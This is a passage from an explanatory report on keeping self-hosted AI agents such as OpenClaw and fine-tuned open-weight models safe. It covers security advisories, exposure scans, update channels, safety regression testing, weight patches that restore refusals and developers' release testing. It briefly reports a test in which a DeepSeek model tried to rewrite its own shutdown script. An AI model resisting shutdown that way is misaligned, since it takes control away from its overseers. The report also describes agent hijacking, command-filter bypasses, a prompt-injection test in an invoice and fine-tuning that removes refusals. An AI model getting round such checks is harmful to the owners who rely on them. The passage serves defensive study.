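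The February flaw also got around the Gateway's local-only default. BeyondMachines' *OpenClaw Patches High-Severity Website-to-Local Hijacking Vulnerability* reports that when a connection came from the owner's computer, the Gateway did not limit password guesses or require approval for new devices. A malicious website open in the owner's browser could exploit both gaps to take over the agent.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Control that failed, or other change |
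|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 2026.1.29 | Protection of the login token, a command check in the Mac app, and the sandbox |
| February | 2026.2.25 | Limits on password guesses and approval of new devices |
| April | 2026.4.20 and 2026.4.22 | Further security fixes |
| July 30 | 2026.6.33 | First release on a slower branch that receives fixes but few new features |
| August 30 | 2026.8.1 (version 2.0) | Fixes from the Trail of Bits audit, which also went into 2026.7.33 on the slower branch |
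| By September 26 | 2026.8.11 of the iPhone app | A check that the app is talking to the owner's real Gateway |

These releases cover only a small part of what owners had to keep up with. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, or about six a day. The first wave of 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The advisories varied a good deal in severity, but an owner who updated in mid-February could not have assumed they were still safe a few days later.

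Several advisories could also share one cause. OpenClaw's command filter checked commands by their text, and researchers found several unrelated ways to write a forbidden command so that it looked permitted. Patching one of these bypasses left the others open. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that repairs to one part of the program do little against attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts.

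Security notices can also be wrong. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), published on March 9 by the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WASOC), describes a website hijack that needs no action by the user. This description matches the February flaw, but the notice lists only versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. An administrator running a version from early February would have concluded that no update was necessary. The notice also links to a website other than the project's own. Encouraging administrators to follow links to unofficial sites is risky, because Cruz reports that impostors set up lookalike sites and a cloned code repository when the project changed its name.

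### What exposure scans count

A scanner looks for exposed OpenClaw installations by sending requests to public internet addresses and checking the replies for signs of the software, such as a page title or icon. A match shows that something resembling OpenClaw answered at that moment. The scan doesn't reveal what the agent is allowed to do or whether its sandbox is on.

The main early counts come from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz, and the security company SecurityScorecard, whose total appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The March count comes from a Censys search described in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

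| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Control pages that showed one of the project's two earlier names |
| Bitsight | January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 | Distinct installations seen on any day, on the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 | Installations on 28,663 internet addresses |
| Censys | March 31 | 63,070 | Live installations on four ports |

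These figures don't show whether exposure rose or fell. CyberDesserts reports a 53% drop between February and the end of March, but it compares a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 with the Censys figure of 63,070. Censys' own count roughly tripled between January and March, but those counts aren't directly comparable either, because the January search covered only the older names.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March, eight times the Censys figure for the same period. The Censys figure is more credible because CyberDesserts published the search behind it and counted only installations that had responded within the previous day or so.

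Two more counts appeared in May, one of about 65,000 installations and one of about 180,000. They can't simply be added, because two scanners that search the same internet will find many of the same machines. If both counts were accurate and from the same day, the true total would be between 180,000, if the larger count included everything in the smaller, and 245,000, if they had no installations in common. The counts may also have used different definitions or included machines that had since gone offline, which would make that range unreliable.

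An exposed installation isn't necessarily vulnerable, since Censys found that most of the control pages it could reach still required a token. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the same company's research, put the share at 63%. SecurityScorecard updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so the two figures may be from different times. The share also depends on whether installations or addresses are counted. Techzine's 12,812 installations open to remote takeover are 32% of the installations but 45% of the addresses.

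Installations that scanners can't see may also be unsafe. The January and February flaws both endangered installations that accepted only local connections, so scans miss many of the owners who most needed those fixes. CyberDesserts notes that closing the port also removes an installation from the count without changing what the agent can do.

Scanning can help warn an owner who doesn't follow the project's news. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2021), a regularly updated report format from a non-profit scanning organisation, alerts subscribers to machines on their networks that "may have a vulnerability". If the owner rents a cloud server, though, the warning may go to the cloud company, which would have to pass it on.

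### How many installations are out of date

The best figure for outdated OpenClaw installations comes from the project's name changes. It was called Clawdbot until January 27, then Moltbot for a few days, and its control page displays the name. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an outside review of a report published on February 9, gives the shares of exposed installations as 39.5% Clawdbot, 38.5% Moltbot and 22.0% OpenClaw. So eleven days after the January 29 release, 78% still displayed a name from before it.

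Some owners were slow to update, but other people were newly installing an outdated version. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the project had dropped that name, and did not find out why. Before the final name change, owners could also run the agent without a login.

The 78% figure is far higher than the 35.4% that SecurityScorecard flagged as vulnerable, so SecurityScorecard presumably did not flag installations for an old name alone. The 78% also covers only exposed installations, whose owners may be less careful than most, and only the project's first hectic weeks, so it is a poor guide to how many people run old versions now.

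Other self-hosted AI software has similar problems. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) collected version numbers from live services and compared them with lists of known flaws. The table shows the results for four widely used programs and the total across all programs in the study.

| Software | Live services | Running a version with severe known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
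| Ollama, which runs models | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Open WebUI, a chat page for models | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Dify, which builds AI applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Gradio, which builds demonstration pages | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| All programs | 63,243 | 28,870 | 46% |

Gradio's low share doesn't prove that its users update faster, since its recent versions may have had fewer severe flaws. A version number also can't show whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Measuring how quickly people adopt a fix would require scanning the same installations before and after its release.

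Patching probably also depends on who hosts the installation. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 publicly reachable AI services in April 2025. Amazon hosted 88,257 of them, but more than 100,000 were spread across small cloud companies, universities, hobbyists and others. Hou and colleagues expect large platforms to patch efficiently and the rest to patch inconsistently, but they did not measure how fast either group updated.

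### An illustrative calculation

Counting installed updates overstates protection when a fix depends on a setting. The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 installations, 70% of their owners adopt a fix, and 80% of those owners keep the repaired control switched on:

protected = 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 560

Of the 440 unprotected installations, 300 never received the fix and 140 have it but don't use it. A scan that checked only version numbers would report 700 installations as safe. Raising adoption from 70% to 90% would increase the number protected to 720. Making the control impossible to turn off, with adoption still at 70%, would increase it to 700.

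The second percentage is 100% for a flaw that no setting affects, so only adoption matters. It could be very low for a repair to OpenClaw's sandbox, which is off by default.

### When the new version causes trouble

Some updates introduce flaws. OpenClaw's iPhone app saves a fingerprint of the owner's Gateway to recognise an impostor. OffSeq's *OpenClaw for iOS versions >= 2026.7.1 and < 2026.8.11 do not enforce* (2026) reports that those versions did not enforce this check in the control page. An owner who stayed on a June version would have avoided this flaw, while one who updated in July would have needed a second update to remove it.

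Updates can also disrupt a working installation. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without a login, a sensible change that could lock out owners who had relied on that option. Version 2.0 moved stored sessions into a new database, and Pogorelec advised owners to back up before upgrading.

Version 2.0 contained roughly half of all the code contributions OpenClaw had ever accepted, according to the project's own account, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026). It also included the fixes from the security audit. Owners who upgraded to get the fixes had to accept thousands of unrelated changes, while cautious owners who waited to see whether anything broke had to go without the fixes.

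### Automatic updates and pinned versions

The main argument for automatic updates is the pace of releases. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, and few owners would read the notes for each. An owner who turns on the auto-updater gives up some control. The updater waits for the agent to finish its work and then starts a one-minute countdown, but after 15 minutes it goes ahead even if a task is still running. An administrator can postpone the update once, for an hour.

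Owners can pin an agent to one version, as they can a model file. A hospital can then test that version with its own tools, but the pin is safe only if someone reads the security notices and has time to test each replacement. OpenClaw's command for installing a particular version doesn't create a lasting pin, because the next ordinary update follows the owner's saved channel, according to OpenClaw's *Release channels*.

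For a small firm with no technical staff, automatic updates with regular backups are probably the better choice. A bad release can do damage, but many owners will get the correction through the same updater, whereas a forgotten version pin leaves every later flaw unpatched until someone remembers it. The case for pinning is stronger for an organisation that can test a new release within a day or two, because testing delays fixes only briefly and can catch a faulty update before it reaches patients or customers.

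### Long-term support

Long-term support gives owners security fixes without frequent new features. Developers copy each fix from the newest release into an older, more stable one, a practice called backporting. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduced a branch of this kind, called "extended-stable", in July. The branch's first release, 2026.6.33, added later security and reliability fixes to a June version. According to ClawBeat, the audit fixes reached the branch in 2026.7.33, so its users could get them without moving to version 2.0.

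OpenClaw's "long-term" support is short. OpenClaw supports each monthly line only until the next one appears, with a minimum of one month. The branch never updates automatically, even for owners who have turned the auto-updater on, so an owner who chooses it for stability and then leaves it alone for a few months will miss several rounds of fixes. The installation command in the announcement doesn't save the choice of branch, so an owner who uses only that command may return to the fast releases at the next update.

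Support for this branch covers only part of an installation. OpenClaw's documentation initially lists only the Slack, Discord and Codex plugins as covered. A firm whose agent works through WhatsApp would need to check separately whether that plugin receives fixes.

Backporting also complicates scans and notices. A notice that listed every version before 2026.8.1 as vulnerable to the flaws found in the audit would wrongly include 2026.7.33. An owner might then abandon a patched version or learn to ignore the warnings.

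### Forks and abandoned copies

A fork is a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that companies often build proprietary agents by forking open-source projects such as OpenClaw or borrowing their ideas. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, the maintainers of each fork have to notice the fix, adapt it to their own code, which may have changed, and publish a new release. Their customers may not know that the product contains OpenClaw code, so they may not realize that a notice about OpenClaw applies to them.

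Simple copies can fall behind in the same way. Someone published a copy of OpenClaw under another package name, and its documentation includes the page *Development channels*. The copy is version 2026.2.4, which is older than the fix for the February flaw. Its publisher may have released newer versions since, but anyone who installed this one has to get an update from that publisher or switch to the original.

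Skills, the add-ons for OpenClaw, can lose their maintainers even when the main program is well maintained. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied OpenClaw's public skill registry and found that people had created most of the skills listed in June within a two-month period. By the end of the study, both new listings and work on OpenClaw's core code were falling from their spring peaks. The most popular tenth of the skills received 47% of the downloads, so more than half went to less popular ones. Some creators of these less popular skills have probably stopped maintaining them, and updating OpenClaw won't repair a faulty skill that nobody maintains.

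An active project can also stop updating the release line or download label that an owner follows. LiteLLM, a self-hosted program that connects applications to different models, has supported only its four most recent stable lines since June 29, 2026. In *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, LiteLLM also announced plans to stop updating an older download label on September 1. Installations that follow the label would keep working after that date but would find no new updates when they checked.

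## Testing and repairing safety after a change

An owner who updates an agent, fine-tunes a model or switches to a smaller file can't tell from a version number whether the safety controls still work. Han and Takahashi found that the safety notes in a derivative's description were no substitute for testing it. Software developers handle the same problem with regression testing, which means running the same tests before and after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. For the clinic, the procedure could look like this:

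1. Record the current system, including the model file's revision and checksum, the number of bits per weight, the chat template, the system prompt, and the agent's version and permissions.
2. Run the safety and ability tests on it, and keep every answer as well as the scores.
3. Decide how large a decline would be unacceptable.
4. Make one change.
5. Repeat the same tests with the same settings and the same judge.
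6. Accept the change, repair the model and test again, or restore the old version.

If the clinic fine-tunes its model, quantizes it and updates the agent on the same day, and the model then refuses less often, the clinic won't know which change to undo. A repair is also a change, and so is quantizing the repaired model.

The clinic can easily restore an old model if it kept the file. But restoring old agent software can bring back security flaws that the update fixed, so it is usually better to keep the update and turn off the affected feature until a fix is released.

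*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a collection of repair and testing programs that carries out part of this routine. SafeTune can store a repaired model as a numbered version that the owner can roll back, and it releases the model only if the model passes set safety thresholds.

### What to measure

The most obvious measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Results can vary widely between public collections of such requests. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one collection and only 22.1% in another. The clinic should therefore test with several collections and look at each score separately.

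Public collections can also miss the harms that matter most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests designed to draw out unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. These lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had just 24 prompts. If so, the fall in refusals from two to none could easily be chance, but the rise in biased answers from 16 to 23 probably isn't.

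A model that refuses every request, or can no longer write coherently, would look safe on a test that measures only harmful compliance. Needless refusals therefore need a separate test made up of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous, which a clinic's model should be able to answer. General ability also needs a test, preferably using the clinic's own summaries as well as a public test.

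For an agent, the owner also has to count unsafe actions, because a model that refuses a request in a chat may still carry it out with tools. The small firm could run its invoice agent in a sandbox with dummy accounts and hide a request for the customer list in a test invoice. It should record whether the model tried to email the list and whether the permissions blocked it. Any attempt means the model needs attention, and if the email went out, the permission settings do too. The firm should also check that the agent still finishes ordinary jobs.

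### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the clinic's model answers 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the clinic wants to notice if that rises to 10%. The number of prompts it needs for each version is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For the clinic, n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts. Smaller changes need far more:

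| Rise in harmful compliance | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | 140 |
| From 5% to 10% | 430 |
| From 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| From 5% to 6% | 8,100 |

The formula assumes that the two versions get different prompts. The clinic can use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and analyzing only those whose result changed. If 6% of prompts switch from a refusal to an answer and 1% switch the other way, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the 5-point rise.

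A very small test can be falsely reassuring. A model that would answer 14% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing 20 in a row, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 300 refusals in a row. Even then, the result applies only to requests like those in the test, and the clinic would learn much less from 300 rewordings of the same ten questions.

### Patches for a model's weights

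If refusals have fallen too far, the clinic may be able to repair the model instead of starting again. It would use a weight-level safety patch, a small change or add-on that restores refusals lost in fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model can often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the patch doesn't have to teach this from scratch. The main kinds of patch differ in what their makers need to build them and how much work each new derivative takes.

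| Patch | What its maker needs | Work for each new derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on taken from the original model | The developer's safety-trained model, plus harmful and harmless prompts | Load the add-on |
| Add-on trained on a simulated decline | The original model, harmful answers, refusals and ordinary tasks | Load the add-on |
| Retraining on one example | One harmful question with a refusal | A minute or two of training |
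| Learned prefix | A safer model to imitate | Train a new prefix if the derivative behaves differently |

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter, which they published with their audit of derivatives, is of the first kind. The developer's safety-trained model reads harmful and harmless prompts while a program records its activations at the end of each one. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction, v, for each block of the model. The add-on then changes the block's weights, W:

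new W = W + λ · v(vᵀW)

The added term increases the part of the block's output that lies along v by a proportion λ. With λ at 0.2, the value for the smaller models, an output of 5 units along v becomes 6, and anything at right angles to v stays the same. The patch therefore amplifies a signal that the fine-tuned model still produces, and it would have little to amplify if fine-tuning had erased that signal.

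Finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for models with 1 to 2 billion weights. One add-on fits every derivative of the same original model, and an owner can load or unload it like a LoRA file. The table gives the average change in each group of derivatives on the four axes from the audit. A plus sign means an improvement.

| Axis | Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B (4) | Llama-3.1-8B (4) | Qwen3.5-27B (4) |
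|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Cyber | +2.9 | +9.0 | +3.9 | +3.1 |
| Excess | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −7.6 |
| General | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −2.5 |

On the small Llama models, the 8.5-point gain in safety exceeded the 4.9 points lost in fine-tuning. Their unchanged general score is weak evidence that the patch preserves ability, because they averaged only 7.3 out of 100 before it and had little ability to lose. The drawback is clearer in the largest models, which dropped 7.6 points on the excess axis, meaning they refused more harmless requests.

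The Qwen models had sharper trade-offs when Han and Takahashi tried a stronger version of the patch, which uses a single direction throughout the model with λ at 1. It raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points and their safety score by 12.2, but it lowered their general score by 12.8 points and cut the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests they answered from 26.3% to 4.6%. On the small Llama models, the same version lowered the general score by only 2.5 points and the excess score by only 5.5.

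An average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular model will improve. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives had lower overall scores with the standard patch. One of them scored lower because many of the harmless prompts sounded suspicious, so the patch pushed the model away from answering such requests. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions instead, a 4.8-point loss on the excess axis became a 1.2-point gain. The same replacement also helped a Qwen derivative on that axis, but reduced its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

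Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose a similar patch that affects only the part of the weights most active on harmful prompts, so that responses to ordinary requests stay mostly unchanged. In a preliminary test, they patched a medical version of Llama 2 without that restriction. Using the original model's direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. An owner who plans to fine-tune a model therefore has a good reason to keep a copy of the original.

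### Training a patch on a simulated decline

A patch that works on a slightly weakened model may fail on a badly weakened one. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its patch, an add-on to the model, against many degrees of damage. It first trains a copy of the original model for one step on a mix of harmful answers and ordinary tasks. It then freezes the copy and adjusts the patch so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still do the tasks. Repeating these two steps steadily weakens the copy, so the patch must work against increasing damage.

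Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the models gave safe responses to between 2% and 18% of harmful requests without the patch, and to all of them with it. When the training data mixed harmful examples with ordinary tasks, the patched models gave safe responses at least 94% of the time. Their accuracy at summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving maths problems stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models' accuracy. When fine-tuning ran for 30 passes through the data instead of 5, the lowest safe-response rate with the patch was 98.7%.

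These are the best figures for any of the patches, but they don't show whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, which the clinic needs to know. The tasks were conversation summaries and maths problems, which rarely sound dangerous, so a model that refused every question about overdoses could still score well on both safety and the tasks. Li and colleagues leave fine judgements about what counts as safe to future work.

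### One example or a learned prefix

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them ten times on a single example, which paired a question about getting past security checks with a refusal to answer it. In the experiment closest to the clinic's work, they first fine-tuned three models to summarise conversations.

| Harmful requests answered | Original | After fine-tuning | After the repair |
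|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Summary quality fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair worked at least as well after the researchers had instead trained the models on 100 harmful examples, which had raised harmful compliance above 95%.

One example can be enough to restore safety because refusals of very different requests push the weights in similar directions. For three of the models, the main directions in which a single general refusal pushed the weights overlapped by 0.83 to 0.94 with those for a set of 256 examples, where 1 is complete overlap. The choice of example still mattered. In a badly corrupted Llama 2 model, a general refusal reduced harmful compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Adding more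 examples improved safety little and made the models worse at their tasks.

Li and colleagues re-tested this method and got much less consistent results. After harmful fine-tuning, the repaired models responded safely to between 2% and 100% of requests, depending on the model and the data. The two groups used different harmful data and test questions, and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, the range is too wide for the clinic to assume that one example is enough.

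A learned prefix can change how a model answers without changing its weights. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place 50 artificial tokens in front of every prompt. Training adjusts the numbers that represent these tokens until the model answers more like a safer model. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, so a developer could send it to customers as a tiny file.

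The prefix reduced a toxicity score by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA add-on about 200 times its size. It slowed the model by 2.5%, while the LoRA add-on slowed it by 24%. On 320 harmful requests, three quantized models with prefixes gave unsafe answers about as rarely as the safer models they imitated.

Prefixes for different problems don't combine easily. One prefix cut the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43% on a set of difficult prompts, but averaging it with a prefix for gender bias brought the rate back to 100%. The bias prefix alone seemed to eliminate toxic output, but Arif and colleagues don't count this as a success because the quality of the text dropped sharply. Training one prefix on both problems in turn worked better than averaging and produced a toxic rate of 58%.

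### Comparing repairs under one protocol

Those studies repaired different sets of models and chose their own tests, so their scores can't be ranked against one another. Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to compare several methods on the same tests. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The size of the drop was hard to predict from the subject of the data. Training on computer code lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by only 0.3 percentage points but Llama-3.2-3B's by 64.5.

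The comparison covers three kinds of repair. Weight arithmetic subtracts the original model's weights from those of a version with extra safety training, then adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's weights. This takes seconds. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning from the original model while protecting its refusals. It takes hours and needs the training data. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model against harmful answers. The table gives the average refusal rate across seven collections of harmful requests.

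| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Weight arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Weight arithmetic did best when the damage was slight, and the slower methods did better when it was severe. Constrained retraining has an advantage here because it starts from the undamaged original. Many of the repaired models also refused far more often than the originals. A rise in the refusal rate from 78.1% to 99.1% might be an improvement, or the model might now refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety, and SafeTune scores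 needless refusals separately.

One repair method reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero. Several forms of constrained retraining, including one based on TAR, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points between the better methods mean little.

Another experiment by Seth and colleagues closely resembles the clinic's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A method that blends in safer weights layer by layer took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%. After this repair, the model's score on medical exam questions rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, slightly above the original model's 52.5%. Its refusal rate was still 15 points below the original's, so a clinic that had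 set its limit at a 10-point decline would have to reject the model or try another repair.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the patch. Weight arithmetic at full strength left the same medical model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and answering 20.7% of the exam questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options. At one fifth of that strength, the model refused 72.0% and answered 50.0% correctly. An owner who tries several strengths should choose one using one set of prompts and run the final test on another, because scores on the first set will overstate how well the chosen strength works.

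### When the judges disagree

Most of these results rely on another model to classify answers as harmful or not. Han and Takahashi used three judge models and took the majority verdict. They also rescored the answers with one judge at a time, leaving out a few derivatives whose scores had shifted too far. For the small Llama models, the 8.5-point safety gain became 12.1 with one judge and −0.1 with each of the other two. For the small Qwen models, the gain was 3.5 points by majority verdict, but single-judge results ranged from +2.0 to −22.0.

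A majority vote can show a gain that two of the three judges don't, because it depends on which answers the judges agree about. Suppose that one judge labels every answer unsafe and the other two each label 50 of 100 answers safe. Before the patch, those two label different halves safe, so no answer has a safe majority. After the patch, they label the same half safe, so 50 answers do, although neither judge's total has changed. The 8.5 points are therefore weak evidence about how much safer the patched models are.

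Some verdicts were doubtful. One answer counted as harmful although it opened with an apology and a refusal. Another verdict changed after the patch even though the opening of the answer stayed almost identical. Han and Takahashi had no human ratings to settle such cases. A separate AI judge agreed with the majority on 79.2% of a sample from one test of harmful requests, but on only 52.5% of a sample about computer attacks, which is not much better than a coin toss.

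Judging errors also increase the number of prompts a test needs. Suppose the clinic's judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A true rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% would then appear as a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%. Putting those figures into the formula gives about 1,050 prompts for each version instead of 430.

Testing more prompts doesn't help if the change also makes the judge less accurate. Fine-tuning can alter a model's style, and a judge that recognised the old refusals may miss the new ones, as happened with the curly apostrophes. The best check is for a person to read the answers whose verdict changed. If 7% of 430 verdicts change, a member of staff could read the roughly 30 pairs of answers in an afternoon.

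### What a repair can't prevent

These repairs depend on the owner wanting a safe model, because anyone who controls the installation can unload an add-on, leave out a prefix or retrain a repaired model. Li and colleagues designed their patch for companies that fine-tune models for customers, and they assume that customers never receive the weights or the patch. Han and Takahashi likewise tested against people who can only send prompts to a patched model. They warn that someone could adapt their add-on to weaken refusals, and they plan to release it in stages after checking for possible misuse.

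A careful owner can also undo a repair by accident. Seth and colleagues leave open whether repaired models stay safe through further rounds of fine-tuning. If the clinic adds next year's consultation notes to its training data, it will have to rerun the whole set of tests.

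## Release decisions and responsibility for upkeep

If a repair fails, the clinic can go back to its old model file, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model. The developer therefore has to determine before release whether the model and every version that other people could make from it are safe.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. A company can judge a hosted model as it will run, with its refusals, system prompt and monitoring in place. For open weights, the framework recommends judging the model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through further training. The limit on dangerous abilities should be lower for open models, because an ability that is tolerable behind a company's filters may be too dangerous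 in a model that anyone can download.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers wanted to know how capable an attacker could make the model, and whether the result would exceed what people could already get elsewhere. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

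The imagined attacker had technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. The researchers then trained it to do better at biology and at hacking exercises.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

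| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Much better on some tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on the hardest competition problems, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Never better |
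| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

In the simulated network attacks, no model completed any task without hints. According to OpenAI's model card, its internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions didn't reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

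The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models. The comparison with o3 may understate what gpt-oss can do, because the researchers used fairly small data sets and simple tools. They also acknowledge that restoring the filtered-out biology documents might have made the model more capable. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

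The study helps explain why data filtering had so little effect in gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out hazardous text but cut several biology data sets only by about half, and the model did as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also dated. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so it can't replace a test of a current model. OpenAI had treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month before it released gpt-oss, and it warned that even small open models might reach that level.

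### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely used model families, choosing the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 |
| Training meant to resist tampering | 0 |
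| Tests of deliberately altered versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 |

Even the six mentions of training data are limited. Two are at most three sentences long, and some describe later safety training rather than filtering of the original text. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. They also left out safeguards that aren't specific to open weights, so they didn't count the guard models published by Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA. Still, a clinic choosing among these models in 2025 could have found only one developer's account of what happened when someone tried to corrupt its model.

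At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has since described such a test. The American company, led by Mira Murati, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, trials by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. NVIDIA's page for Inkling also mentions tests of versions with refusals suppressed.

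DeepSeek published a summary of its new release policy on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for the company's hosted service will no longer cover the release of a model's weights, which will need separate approval. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to open without the filters of its hosted service, which is closer to how owners will run the model. But switching off a filter is a much milder change than retraining, and 刘 describes no tests of retrained copies.

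ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Concordia's own framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The test is some evidence that it does, though not conclusive.

### Releasing a model in stages

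A developer can offer more limited kinds of access before publishing a model's weights. Each earlier stage can reveal problems while the developer can still address them.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private access for chosen testers | Dangerous abilities and gaps in refusals | Retrain the model or cancel the release |
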